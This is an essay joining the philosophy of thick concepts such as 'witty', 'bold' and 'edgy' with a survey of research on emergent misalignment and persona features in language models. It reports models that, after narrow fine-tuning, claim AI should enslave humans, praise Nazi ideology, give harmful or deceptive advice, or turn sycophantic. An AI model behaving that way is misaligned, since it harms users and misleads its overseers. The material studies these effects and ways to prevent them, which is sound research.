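In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle treats wit as a virtue between two faults. Buffoons will say anything for a laugh, even if it hurts the person they are joking about. Boors never joke and resent people who do. A witty person jokes with tact. But in the *Rhetoric*, when he describes the young, he calls wit educated insolence. His word for insolence, *hubris*, covers shaming someone for the pleasure of it, so here wit sounds like a polished form of aggression.

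Modern English "witty" doesn't require tact. Calling a remark witty describes it as quick, apt and funny and praises its cleverness, but we can also call a book review both witty and vicious. Aristotle complains about a similar usage, saying that most people enjoy joking more than they should and so call even buffoons witty.

Calling a joke witty usually reflects the audience's point of view. The person the joke is about may agree, but he has to judge it as a spectator would, setting aside how it affected him.

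A speaker who calls a joke witty can take back some of that praise but not all of it. "It was witty, but I don't mean it was a good thing to say" sounds fine, while "It was witty, but I don't mean it was clever or amusing" sounds like a contradiction. So approval of the joke as a joke seems to be part of the meaning of "witty", and approval of telling it comes, at most, from how people use the word. The sentences in the experiments don't distinguish these two kinds of approval, because a speaker who isn't "saying something positive" could be withholding either.

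### Bold

"Bold" describes a willingness to take risks or to do openly what others would do cautiously or not at all. People who use it as praise are praising the nerve this takes. Aristotle places courage between cowardice and rashness, and "bold" applies to some courageous acts and some rash ones. Elstein and Hurka's definition of a courageous act requires a goal worth the risk, but a bold act needn't have one, so the man in their example who risks his life for a nickel is certainly bold.

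Whether "bold" is praise or criticism depends heavily on who is speaking and what they stand to lose. Shareholders may praise a plan to bet the company on one product as bold, while employees with mortgages may use the same word as a warning. A "bold claim" often has too little evidence behind it, and in Ireland a bold child is a naughty one.

The praise in "bold" is easy to take back. "It was a bold decision, but I don't mean it was a good one" sounds ordinary, and so does "It was bold, and I'm not saying whether that's good or bad." This fits the pragmatic view better than the evidence from "witty" does. A defender of the semantic view could answer that "bold" is only a description that people often use to praise, not a thick word.

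### Edgy

When it doesn't mean nervous, "edgy" describes something as close to the limit of what a group accepts, or a little past it. Something is edgy only if it strains a norm and might make somebody uncomfortable. A joke that is edgy in a church newsletter may be tame in a comedy club. When people use the word as praise, they approve of straining the norm as daring or fresh, usually from the point of view of those who enjoy seeing it strained. The people whom the norm protects may see it differently.

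A speaker can easily take back the approval that "edgy" conveys, as in "The show was edgy, and I don't mean that as a compliment." People also use the word to mock teenagers who are trying too hard to shock. A parent who dislikes edgy comedy can ask "Is the show edgy?" while hoping the answer is no, and nobody will conclude that she approves of such comedy. Hearers don't seem to assume approval of edginess the way they assume approval of chastity when someone asks a question using "chaste."

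The implication that something breaks a norm is much harder to take back, because it is part of what "edgy" describes. The word doesn't specify which norm, so an edgy haircut may break only a norm of fashion, while an edgy joke may break one of decency. But if someone calls a joke edgy and adds that nobody could possibly mind it, we will wonder what was edgy about it.

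## How does a model come to link a manner of speaking with a character?

Language models seem to link a manner of speaking with a character, much as people who call a joke edgy often have a certain kind of comedian in mind. Much of the text models learn from was written by people whose manner gives some clue to what else they will say. For example, someone who opens a forum post with a sneer is more likely than most to insult somebody later in the post. A model that has to predict the next word can use the sneer to help predict the insult.

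### From predicting text to playing a character

The leading explanation has four steps:

1. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict text by a huge number of speakers. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) notes that inferring a speaker's lasting traits, values and style can make the speaker's text easier to predict.
2. The model develops internal features that correspond to kinds of speaker. A feature, in this sense, is a pattern in the numbers the model computes as it processes text. Because mockery and contempt often come from the same people, their features can overlap or tend to be active together.
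3. Developers train the model to answer as a helpful assistant. This mostly strengthens features that the model already has for helpful, polite speakers.
4. A prompt or further training that calls for one trait strengthens the features linked to it, which makes the same speaker's other traits more likely too.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, set out this explanation at length, though they say that the idea is older and that they aren't sure how much of a model's behaviour it covers. To predict what a training example will do, they ask what sort of character would give that output in reply to that input. Training on the example should make the assistant more like that character. One can write this as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

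$$P(c \mid x, y) = \frac{P(y \mid x, c)\, P(c)}{\sum_{c'} P(y \mid x, c')\, P(c')}$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ is the output and $c$ is a kind of character. $P(c)$ is the probability of that character before the example, and $P(y \mid x, c)$ is the probability that such a character would give that output, given the input.

Suppose that 10% of the funny speakers in the training text are cruel and the rest are kind, and that half of the cruel speakers' jokes are cutting, compared with 5% of the kind speakers'. After one cutting joke, the probability that the speaker is cruel rises from 10% to 53%. If cruel speakers give callous advice 40% of the time and kind ones 2%, the chance of callous advice from this speaker rises from about 6% to 22%, although the joke had nothing to do with advice. Nobody has shown that models carry out this exact calculation, but it explains how a small change in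 manner could affect a model's other behavior.

Marks and colleagues mention a harmless case in which researchers fine-tuned a model on archaic bird names, after which its output gave the number of US states as 38. Many of the people who used those names lived in the 19th century, though the names themselves have nothing to do with American politics.

### What does insecure code have to do with character?

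Most of the evidence comes from training models on bad conduct rather than on a style. In the best-known experiment, reported in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with code that contained an undisclosed security hole. The model then gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to selected questions, most of them unrelated to code. Some answers asserted that AI should enslave humans, and others praised Nazi ideology. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers, while the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 gave them about 50% of the time. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on narrow examples.

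In the researchers' controls, neither training on secure code nor training a model to comply with harmful requests had this effect. The most telling control used the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user explicitly asked for security holes, for example to teach a class. The model learned to write the same code but didn't become similarly misaligned. The persona explanation would predict this, because the new requests changed the apparent intention of whoever wrote the code.

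The effect also appeared in a base model, which has been pretrained but not yet trained as an assistant. So the effect doesn't depend on how a company trains its assistant.

However, a change of character doesn't explain everything. Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on lists of numbers, often including 666 and the like, that a model had produced when instructed to be evil. The resulting misalignment was strongest when the test questions were formatted like the training data. The format shouldn't have mattered so much if training had simply replaced the assistant with a villain.

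### Which features change?

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked inside GPT-4o for the character. They fine-tuned the model on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, and again it became broadly misaligned. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. From 2.1 million features, they picked 1,000 that had become more active after the training. They tested these by steering the model towards or away from each, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

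The strongest of the ten features, called "toxic persona", responds mainly to speech by morally dubious characters. Six of the other nine relate to sarcasm, including sarcastic advice, sarcasm in fiction and scathing reviews. In records of real chats, three of the sarcasm features respond most strongly to instructions to behave as a sarcastic assistant. An ordinary style instruction can therefore activate features that can make GPT-4o misaligned. It doesn't follow that asking for sarcasm makes the model misaligned, because the researchers got that result by strengthening the features about as much as they could without making the text incoherent.

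Other evidence came from o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. After OpenAI rewarded it for giving incorrect advice, its reasoning sometimes referred to a character other than ChatGPT, such as a "bad boy persona" or an "edgy persona".

A likely reason wrong advice activates sarcasm is that people who write absurdly bad advice online are often joking. This would explain why training on obviously wrong advice activated two of the sarcasm features and led to more satirical answers, while subtly wrong advice activated a feature for understatement.

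In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Training on harmful advice strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation and requests to bypass a model's restrictions, and weakened those for refusal and empathetic language. In Gemma 3 27B, steering with a single feature made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. Only about a fifth of the selected features had such an effect, but randomly chosen features almost never did.

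In a version of Gemma 2 9B that had learned to give harmful medical advice, strengthening a feature labelled "polite uncertainty markers" cut the misalignment rate from 27.5% to 1.25%. The model had evidently linked sounding polite and unsure with behaving well. The label may be too narrow, though, because such labels are automatic summaries of the text that activates a feature. This feature may represent a cautious adviser as well as phrases such as "I may be wrong".

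Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes a simpler method, which starts with a named trait. The researchers have a model answer questions under prompts that encourage the trait and prompts that discourage it, then subtract one average pattern of activity from the other:

$$v = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x \in T} h(x) \; - \; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} h(x)$$

$T$ is the set of responses that show the trait, $N$ is the set that don't, and $h(x)$ is the model's internal activity for response $x$. Adding the resulting vector $v$ to the model's activity strengthens the trait. The researchers used two small open models and concentrated on evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making things up), but also tried humour and politeness.

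System prompts that encouraged a trait activated its vector before the model began to write. Training also shifted the model along these vectors, sometimes unexpectedly. After training on maths problems with wrong answers, for example, a model became more evil, more sycophantic and more prone to making things up. This suggests that prompts and training affect a model's character in partly the same way, though only the effects of training last once the prompt is gone.

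*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that persona vectors appear within the first 0.22% of the pretraining of OLMo-3, an open model, and that these early vectors can still steer the finished assistant. The study covered only four traits, but it supports the idea that models learn about characters from ordinary text, long before anyone trains them to be assistants.

### What if only the manner or the taste is bad?

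Insecure code and bad medical advice are harmful in themselves, so these experiments can't show what style does on its own. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) suggests asking what sort of person would excel at a training task and how that person might behave elsewhere. Someone who excels at swearing may be coarse without being cruel, so if the persona explanation is right, a model trained to swear should become coarse but not necessarily evil.

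An experimenter found roughly this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. The forum post *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* describes how another model added swear words to factual answers about topics from Wikipedia. Two models then checked the answers and rejected any that contained new claims or hostility towards the reader, which left about 2,000 for training.

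The resulting model swore and was often rude. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, it sometimes proposed far-left policies such as a global minimum wage. The experimenter read the 75 answers with the worst safety ratings and judged only 10 to be clearly malicious, though a model trained on the original answers produced no clearly malicious ones. In one of the nastier answers, the swearing model demanded help tracking down a woman who had left. The experimenter thought all 75 could have come from the kind of person who swears a lot, and even the harmful ones seemed more like an unpleasant person's behaviour than a cartoon villain's.

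This is weak evidence because it rests mostly on one person's reading of one small model's answers. The automatic ratings were less reliable still, since the judge marked answers down for swearing even when told to ignore it. The result may also have an explanation that doesn't involve a persona, which is that one swear word may make angry or abusive words more likely to follow, whoever the speaker is supposed to be. The experimenter proposed having the original model continue the answers from their first swear word to help distinguish the two explanations.

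In another forum post, *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, Woodruff describes training GPT-4.1 on answers that expressed unpopular tastes in response to open-ended questions about music, architecture and similar subjects. The training data contained no harmful content or swearing, but the model then gave misaligned answers to the standard test questions 15.9% of the time. Training on popular tastes, expressed just as forcefully, led to much less misalignment. Unpopular tastes still had the effect when they were stated mildly with a long explanation, so forceful wording does not seem to be responsible. The results also held up in Qwen2.5 32B, so they do not seem to be peculiar to one model.

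However, Woodruff chose the tastes after noticing that models that were already misaligned tended to prefer unpopular things. The experiment therefore shows that the link works in both directions, but not that every unusual taste would make a model misaligned.

It also isn't clear what kind of person the model inferred from these tastes. Readers of the post suggested that the person might be evil, hold unpopular opinions of every kind, or be edgy and want a reaction. One pointed out that someone who names a widely mocked band with a smirk is trying to provoke people, while someone who names it with embarrassment probably just likes the band. Training a model on embarrassed answers could test this distinction. If the misalignment disappeared, the attitude towards the audience would be a better explanation than the taste.

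### Do assistants pick up habits from sarcastic characters?

Experiments with invented habits can test the link more directly, because the researchers know where each habit came from. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes fine-tuning Kimi K2.6 on 8,000 short stories about people helping each other. In half of them the helper was polite, and in the other half the helper was of a different type, such as dismissive or sarcastic. Whenever someone told a helper not to do something, one type started talking about bees and the other about crows. The researchers repeated the training with the animals swapped, in case one habit was easier to learn.

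The researchers then told the model in ordinary chats not to do something. It showed the polite helpers' habit about 50% of the time and the dismissive helpers' habit about 10% of the time. The polite helpers also had more influence than the sarcastic ones, even though the sarcastic ones gave useful help. So the default assistant mostly picks up habits from characters who resemble it.

A system prompt that gave the model a sarcastic persona reversed this, making the sarcastic helpers' habit the more common one. The model had evidently learned both habits and used whichever matched its current persona. In a related test, some characters were sarcastic, ended their replies in French and answered with lists. Adding more of these properties to the prompt generally made those characters' habit more common.

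This is the clearest evidence that a manner of speaking can bring with it behavior that happened to accompany it in the training text. Talking about crows is an arbitrary habit, like the talk of goblins in OpenAI's models, and isn't part of what "sarcastic" means.

Models can pick up harmful habits in the same way. When 100 of 6,000 stories showed a helper giving subtly harmful advice after an insult, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with rude users and in none with polite ones. Models can also learn a trait from hints. Some stories suggested only through body language that a helper liked or disliked spreadsheets. Given a choice between a spreadsheet task and emotional support, Kimi chose the spreadsheet task 66% of the time after stories where the helper seemed to like spreadsheets, 43% after neutral stories, and 16% after stories where the helper seemed to dislike them.

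These results complicate the persona selection model. A story about two other people isn't direct evidence of what the assistant is like, and pretraining probably didn't teach the model about a kind of person who mentions bees when told not to do something. The researchers suggest that the model matches internal states instead. If its state during a chat resembles the state in which it learned a habit, the habit becomes more likely. On this account, a style instruction can have side effects just by putting the model in a similar state, even if it doesn't imply a believable person.

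The researchers used other models to write the stories, then trained Kimi on them in concentrated form. When they mixed the stories with data more like real pretraining data, the links in a base model became much weaker, so a few odd characters in a large training set may matter less than we would expect from these numbers.

### Do the features represent style, character or the link between them?

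Some features seem to represent style. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for the texts that most strongly activated the features behind misalignment. The villain features responded mostly to a few topics, such as fictional antagonists and coercive control. The sarcasm features responded to documents that varied widely in subject and shared only irony, mockery and cynical criticism.

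The features are also partly independent. Wang and colleagues found that the ten strongest were more alike than random features but not equivalent. Strengthening the toxic persona feature made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase factual errors, while strengthening the satire feature did cause factual errors. If GPT-4o had a single feature for a nasty, sarcastic person, these faults would have increased together.

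But the text that activates a feature doesn't always show what the feature represents. The sarcastic advice feature responds to long satirical passages in which a sarcastic tone and reckless advice appear together, so it could represent the tone, the recklessness or both. Telling these apart would take examples such as a sarcastic doctor who gives sound advice and a courteous one who gives dangerous advice.

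*Story Imprinting* makes a similar comparison. Its sarcastic and polite helpers were both useful and differed mainly in manner. Its saboteurs seemed helpful but gave subtly harmful advice, so they differed from the polite helpers mainly in conduct. In both cases, the assistant took its habits more often from the polite, truly helpful characters. This suggests that manner and conduct both affect which characters resemble the assistant, although the stories may have differed in other ways.

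Models probably represent manners and characters separately to some extent, and training text links them because they often occur together. This link needn't always affect the assistant. Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned models on human-written documents that strongly activated the harmful features, and this didn't reliably make the models misaligned. When a model turned the same documents into questions and answers, training on those raised Gemma 3's misalignment rate to about 10%, compared with 4% for questions and answers based on random documents. They suggest that this training linked the assistant's role to a character the model had already learned. A model might therefore learn to associate sarcasm with cruelty from its training text and still answer kindly until something links the assistant's role to the sarcastic speaker.

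### Can developers loosen the links?

Sometimes developers only need to change what the training examples imply about the model's character. Writing insecure code, for example, is no longer a sign of malice when the user asks for it. In inoculation prompting, developers add a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training examples, so that the model seems merely to be following instructions. Marks and colleagues compare this to a school play, where praising a child for playing a bully teaches acting, whereas praise for real bullying would teach the child to bully. By the same reasoning, a developer might train a model on cutting jokes but present them as requested performances.

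A small amount of ordinary training can also reverse emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had learned to write insecure code and trained it on 120 examples of secure code, which lowered its misalignment score to 0.1%. A similar amount of correct health advice lowered it to 0.5%, but the model retrained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. The bad character was therefore at least partly separable from the habit of writing insecure code. Some other kinds of misbehaviour hadn't fully returned to normal after the retraining.

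Anthropic tried adding the evil vector during training and removing it afterwards. Because the vector already supplied the evil tendency, the model learned less of it from the data. In two small models, this limited unwanted changes of character with little loss of general ability. Training normally and then subtracting the vector also worked, but made the models less capable.

Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, found that in small models much of a persona depends on only a few attention heads, components that carry information from one part of a text to another. In both Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, three heads had an especially strong effect on persona. Switching off these heads and some similar ones in Qwen made its personas much weaker but left its general knowledge and the coherence of its text nearly unchanged. Steering only the three heads also allowed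 much more humour before the text became incoherent, with an average score of 60.7 out of 100, compared with 17.8 for the usual method.

This is good evidence that a small model's manner can be separated from its knowledge. It is weaker evidence that one manner can be separated from another, because the same three heads carried humour, evil and sycophancy. Each trait still had its own pattern within those heads, so the overlap doesn't prove that adding humour also adds evil. In two larger models, the important heads were spread over several layers, and separation may be harder there.

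An experimenter on a forum has tried creating and removing links between style and character in small Qwen models. To create one, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model to love owls whenever a removable add-on made it write in capitals. Afterwards, several other ways of making the model write in capitals also brought out the love of owls, though a system prompt mostly didn't.

To weaken the link between narrow and broad misbehaviour, the experimenter repeatedly gave a 7-billion-parameter model a harmful add-on and trained the underlying model to behave normally outside the add-on's subject. Before this training, fine-tuning on bad financial advice made about 51% of the model's answers to general questions misaligned. After five rounds, the same fine-tuning made 26% of them misaligned, but the model still gave bad financial advice about 90% of the time. These are one person's results on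 very small models, but they suggest that developers may be able to weaken the link between a narrow behaviour and a broader one without removing the narrow behaviour.

Links between traits can also be useful. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, added a small amount of training on traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for people's welfare to OpenAI's usual mixture. The model did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations than one trained for the same amount without this data. Rewarding good behaviour only in conversations about health also reduced deception and other misbehaviour in unrelated areas, much as training earlier models on bad health advice had made them behave worse in general.

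The trained model was also harder to push into harmful behaviour with prompts that gave it a bad persona, but it responded as well as before to prompts for helpful behaviour. It was more resistant to harmful fine-tuning too, although the model used for that comparison had received no reinforcement learning, so the new data may not explain all of the improvement. Jagadeesh and colleagues don't report testing instructions to be witty, edgy or sarcastic. If the resistance extends to the side effects of those words, a model with a firmly established good character could adopt a sharp manner with less risk of becoming cruel.

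## Does the debate over thick concepts explain what the models do?

"Witty", "bold" and "warm" are usually words of praise, so the praise in "witty" doesn't account for the harm that came with it. Thick concepts could explain that harm only indirectly.

Evidence from inside models adds to the difficulty. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, started from 360 words that people had rated on 32 scales, such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard. For each scale, they found a direction in a model's internal activity by averaging the differences between ten pairs of opposites. They then moved a word along one direction and asked the model to rate it on another scale:

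$$w' = w + \alpha \|w\| \hat{f}$$

Here $w$ is the model's internal activity for the word, $\hat{f}$ is the direction (scaled to length 1), and $\alpha$ is the strength of the push, set to 0.33. Moving a word towards "beautiful" also changed its ratings on other scales, and the change was larger for scales whose directions were more closely aligned with the "beautiful" direction. The single pattern that explained the most variation among the scales was close to good–bad.

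Pleasant qualities therefore tend to go together in these models, as they do in people's ratings. If "witty" works like other praise, pushing a model towards it should, if anything, make the text kinder, but in the tests on Mistral and Llama 3 it made the text less kind. The comparison is loose, because Kozlowski and Boutyline studied how models rate single words rather than how they write, but it suggests that the insults don't come from the praise itself.

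### How praise could lead to harm

McDowell's argument offers one possible explanation. If nobody can tell which new remarks are witty without understanding what people enjoy in them, a model has to work from those people's point of view. They are usually the audience, and people enjoying a joke may not care much about the person it makes fun of. The model might pick up that indifference while learning what counts as witty.

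The debate also suggests nearly the opposite, that a model might miss some of the evaluation in a thick word. Elstein and Hurka argue that evaluation helps set the word's limits, as when courage requires a goal worth the risk. A model that followed the description and ignored the limits would go too far. This may be what happened when Jones and colleagues asked Llama 3 to write as elegantly as possible. GPT-4 rated the results more pretentious than plain text in 97 of 100 cases and more arrogant in 84. Pretentious writing isn't elegant, so Llama 3 seems to have missed part of the evaluation in the word. But a person asked for maximum elegance might overdo it too.

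If the model goes too far because it ignores the evaluation a word carries, understanding the word better should fix the problem. Only McDowell's account implies that the harm is hard to separate from the style.

### Four explanations and their predictions

The outlook explanation, which follows McDowell, is that people can apply a word like "witty" only from within a certain outlook, and that the model reproduces this outlook, including its unkindness. According to the association explanation, wit and unkindness are separable but often occur together in the training text. The character explanation adds an intermediate step, in which the model infers a kind of speaker from the manner and then behaves as that speaker would. The artefact explanation attributes the apparent effect to the measurement or the fine-tuning.

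These explanations make different predictions, shown here for "witty".

| Explanation | Adding "and be kind" | Describing the manner without the word | Steering inside the model | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlook | Harm falls only as much as wit does | Harm may go, but so does the wit | Removing the unkind attitude also removes the wit | As much harm, or more, because they grasp the outlook better |
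| Association | Harm falls and wit stays | Harm falls if the new words have kinder associations | Wit and harm have overlapping but separable patterns | Less harm if they have learned more exceptions |
| Character | Harm falls if the instruction suggests a kinder speaker | Harm stays if the manner suggests the same speaker | Suppressing the character removes the harm and leaves the wit | Depends on how firmly training has fixed the assistant's character |
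| Artefact | Harm scores fall if the text becomes plainer | Harm scores depend on how strong the request is | No stable link between wit and harm | Depends on the judge and the training method |

More than one explanation may be true. A model could learn an association from text and use it to infer a character, and a biased judge could then score the model too low.

### Can instructions or other wording remove the harm?

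The results for warmth favour the association explanation over the outlook explanation. A prompt for both firmness and proportionate warmth made several recent models less sycophantic without making them colder. If warmth required an outlook that forbids contradicting people, the prompt shouldn't have worked.

The results for humour are less clear. Asking for inoffensive jokes reduced stereotypes but barely changed toxicity. Dogra and colleagues conclude that harmful humour is partly built into what the models have learned about jokes. That may be right, but a strong learned association would produce the same result. The outlook explanation also requires that the jokes would stop being funny without the harm, and nobody measured how funny the inoffensive ones were.

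The study also measured entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability more evenly over possible next words. Average entropy was 2.93 in strongly stereotyped punchlines and 2.74 in those without stereotypes. The models therefore had slightly more options when writing stereotyped punchlines, which is a little surprising if a stereotype was the only way to make the joke funny, though the other options may have been just as stereotyped.

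No published experiment seems to have replaced a style word with a description of the same manner. Jones and colleagues suggest replacing "enthusiastic" with "energetic" to avoid dishonesty, but they didn't test this. Their results show that words for related qualities can have very different effects. When Llama 3 wrote about ordinary topics, GPT-4 rated the text more harassing in 78 out of 100 cases for "humorous", 34 for "quirky" and 6 for "imaginative". Changing the wording could therefore help, although these words also differ in meaning.

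### What do the models' internal workings suggest?

Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, found that 14 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters use largely the same components to judge cruelty, bad manners and ugliness. We might expect them to use separate components if description and evaluation formed a single unit in each thick concept.

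The researchers wrote pairs of phrases that differ in only a few words, such as "Comforting a crying child at the playground" and "Mocking a crying child at the playground". Other pairs concerned prudence, etiquette, the quality of evidence or aesthetics, such as trimming versus hacking the hedges of a historic mansion. Five annotators confirmed which standard each pair involved. The researchers then copied the output of one attention head from the better phrase to the worse one and measured how much the model's verdict changed.

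In each model, the ten heads picked out for their effect on moral verdicts accounted for about the same share of the effect on verdicts by the other standards. Averaged over the models, the share for moral pairs was 1.00 times the share for the others when the prompt included the word "morally", and 0.90 times when it didn't. Adding a single pattern to a model's internal activity also shifted every kind of verdict. Yet the models could still tell the standards apart. When asked which standard a phrase concerned, they agreed with the annotators 81% to 92% of the time.

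This seems to fit Elstein and Hurka's view, on which one thin evaluation combines with different descriptions, better than the view that each word has its own fused concept. But the models answered with thin words such as "acceptable" and "wrong", so the experiment doesn't show how they represent "rude" itself. An inseparabilist can say that the models first classified something as rude or cruel and then used shared components to turn that into a general verdict.

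The overlap may also help explain why training GPT-4.1 on unpopular tastes made some of its other answers misaligned. If a model uses the same components for moral and aesthetic verdicts, training that changes its taste might disturb its moral judgement too. Liga and colleagues didn't test this.

Experiments on persona features and on warmth have found patterns that overlap but are partly separable, as the association and character explanations predict. None has tested whether a witty model stays witty when its unkindness is removed.

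Comparisons between small and large models don't settle much either. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports that in Gemma 3 1B, moving a word along one scale shifted its rating on the most closely aligned scales by about 10 percentage points. The shifts were smaller in the 12B and 27B versions but still substantial. Kozlowski and Boutyline also found much weaker spillover in a 70B model than in a 3B one, but the intended effects were weaker too, so the larger model may have been harder to steer. Without repeating the wit experiment on current models, we can't say whether understanding the word better increases or reduces the harm.

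### Where thickness explains little

The word "enthusiastic" made Llama 3's articles seem less honest, but a person can value enthusiasm without approving of falsehood. A naturalist can be thrilled by a beetle and still describe it accurately. A more likely reason is that much enthusiastic writing is advertising, which exaggerates. The model may have learned to exaggerate from advertisements, or it may have inferred that the writer was a salesman.

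Thickness explains the link between "value of freedom" and manipulation even less well. People who value freedom generally want others to make up their own minds, so a model that adopted their outlook should have become less manipulative. Mistral's edits to support conservatism were more manipulative in 84 of 100 cases, almost the same as for freedom, and its edits to support humility were more opinionated in 80. All three instructions ask the model to promote a value, and a model that has to promote something will probably push its readers.

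Association also better explains the result for "brotherly", a word that normally praises affection and loyalty. GPT-4 rated Llama 3's brotherly writing more offensive in 92 cases and less offensive in 2. Llama 3 may have associated the word with crude banter between men, but there are no published examples to confirm this.

On present evidence, association explains more of these results than an inseparable outlook does. The association often seems to work through an inferred character. For example, one model learned different habits from polite and sarcastic helpers, then switched between them according to its persona. Artefacts probably enlarge some of the effects, especially for warmth, where fine-tuning alone can damage a model. But they can't explain everything, because human annotators also noticed differences, and very warm prompts reduced accuracy without any training.

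A model that was both kind and witty would not refute McDowell's argument. His argument is about the evaluation that a word itself carries, which for "witty" is praise, whereas such a model would show that wit doesn't need cruelty. A model's behaviour also can't settle whether the praise is part of the word's meaning or, as Väyrynen argues, comes from how people use the word, because the model learns both from the same text.

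### Is a language model McDowell's outsider?

Current chatbots are good at applying thick words to new cases. Suppose a man saws most of the way through one rung of a borrowed ladder before returning it. A chatbot will readily call this malicious rather than careless, although it has probably never read about such a case.

One could take this as a refutation of McDowell. The model doesn't belong to the community whose words it uses, and it need not admire or despise anyone. It finds regularities in text and extends them to new cases. McDowell claimed that even in principle an outsider couldn't always do this without trying to make sense of the insiders' admiration. A few clear successes with the right kind of word would therefore prove him wrong, however the model achieved them, as long as it never had to see the point of the praise.

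The best reply is that the model has had more to learn from than McDowell's outsider, since its training text contains the insiders' praise, scolding, excuses, and arguments about borderline cases. McDowell allowed that an outsider could succeed without sharing the community's admiration if she tried to understand it. A model that can predict what people will admire, and what reasons they will give, may have done something similar.

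Pock, Ye and Moore (2023) give this reply some support in *LLMs grasp morality in concept*. They argue that a word gets its meaning from its relations to other things. A child learns what "fairness" means by connecting it with effort, reward and norms of behaviour, and a language model learns similar connections from text. They conclude that models grasp moral concepts before companies train them to behave well. On this view, the model represents the outlooks of the people who wrote the text, though it may do so unevenly because, as they point out, cultures with strong oral traditions leave less text to learn from.

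Their theory supports only part of the reply. A model's training text includes people who value chastity, people who mock it and historians who describe it, so the model can represent the insiders' outlook without adopting it. And if "making sense of" an outlook means more than predicting what people who hold it will say, Pock and colleagues haven't shown that a model does it.

The reply is still more convincing than the refutation, because nobody has put a model in the outsider's position. That would mean training it on text without praise or blame, giving it some examples of chaste behaviour, and seeing whether it could tell if new behaviour was chaste. But it would be almost impossible to remove all the evaluation from enough text to train a capable model.

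A more practical test would suppress the components that an ordinary model uses for verdicts of good and bad. If the model could still tell a cruel act from a painful medical procedure, that would be some evidence for Hare's view that description is enough. If it lost this ability but kept its other knowledge, that would suggest it had been relying on evaluation, as McDowell would expect, and as Elstein and Hurka would too. Current methods are probably too weak to decide the matter. When Liga and colleagues removed the output of the ten heads, the models lost only a fifth to a quarter of their preference for the better phrase.

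### Does a pattern found by a network count as a description?

A trained network is a long calculation that someone with enough time could write out without using "cruel", "good" or any other evaluative word. If the network sorts cases as people do, then what people call cruel seems to follow a non-evaluative pattern. Nobody could understand the written calculation, but Jackson, Pettit and Smith never said the pattern had to be simple. The shapelessness thesis would then be false, or at best a claim about what people can put into words.

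However, the network has found a pattern in what people write about cruel acts, which may not be a pattern in the acts themselves. The phrase "mocking a crying child" already contains an evaluation, because mocking someone is more than laughing near them. The person who chose that word had already largely recognised the cruelty. To find a neutral description of cruel acts, a network would have to start with something closer to film of a playground, and even then people would have to label the films that showed cruelty.

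It is harder to say whether that dependence on people's judgements matters. In *Making Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023) discuss a similar problem with intelligence, which they treat as a thick concept because the word both describes abilities and praises them. To avoid arguments about what counts as intelligence, some psychologists prefer to study Spearman's g, a statistical factor estimated from the tendency of people who do well on one mental task to do well on others. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li reply that studying g doesn't remove the values, because it leaves open how to define narrower abilities, and researchers' views about which abilities matter still influence which tasks they include.

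By the same reasoning, a network trained on people's judgements of cruelty would inherit their values, even if its arithmetic is neutral. One could answer that values often guide what we measure without becoming part of the result. For example, temperature isn't an evaluation, even if people wanted thermometers because they cared about comfort.

The comparison with a thermometer fails when attitudes change. A thermometer still measures temperature correctly if people start to prefer colder rooms. But a network trained on writing from a time when most people approved of caning schoolchildren would probably not classify caning as cruel, and most people would now say that the network was mistaken. The concept may have changed since then, or people may have noticed something that was true all along, and we can't tell which from the network's pattern.

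Language models give good evidence that people use thick words consistently enough for a learner to pick up the pattern from text. This counts against the view that their use has no pattern. It is much weaker evidence that the acts those words describe can also be described neutrally, as Hare's analysis requires.

### When an evaluation passes as a description

Before the recent experiments on style words, writers on AI used the idea of thick concepts mostly to discuss how machines should make judgements. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, says that spelling out thick concepts requires assuming that their descriptive and evaluative parts can be separated. He places Hare and Blackburn on one side of that question and Putnam and Williams on the other. His point applies best to programs that reason from explicit definitions. A language model can learn to use "generous"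 from examples without anyone analysing the word.

But if nobody has analysed the word, it may be hard to see which values guide the model's use of it. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) discusses this concern, among others. Ambiguity collapse happens when a word has several reasonable interpretations and a model settles on one, bypassing the discussion through which people would normally choose. For example, a manager asks a model which applicant is most "qualified". The word might refer to productivity, leadership or fitting in with a team, but the model may name someone as though the answer were a fact about the CVs.

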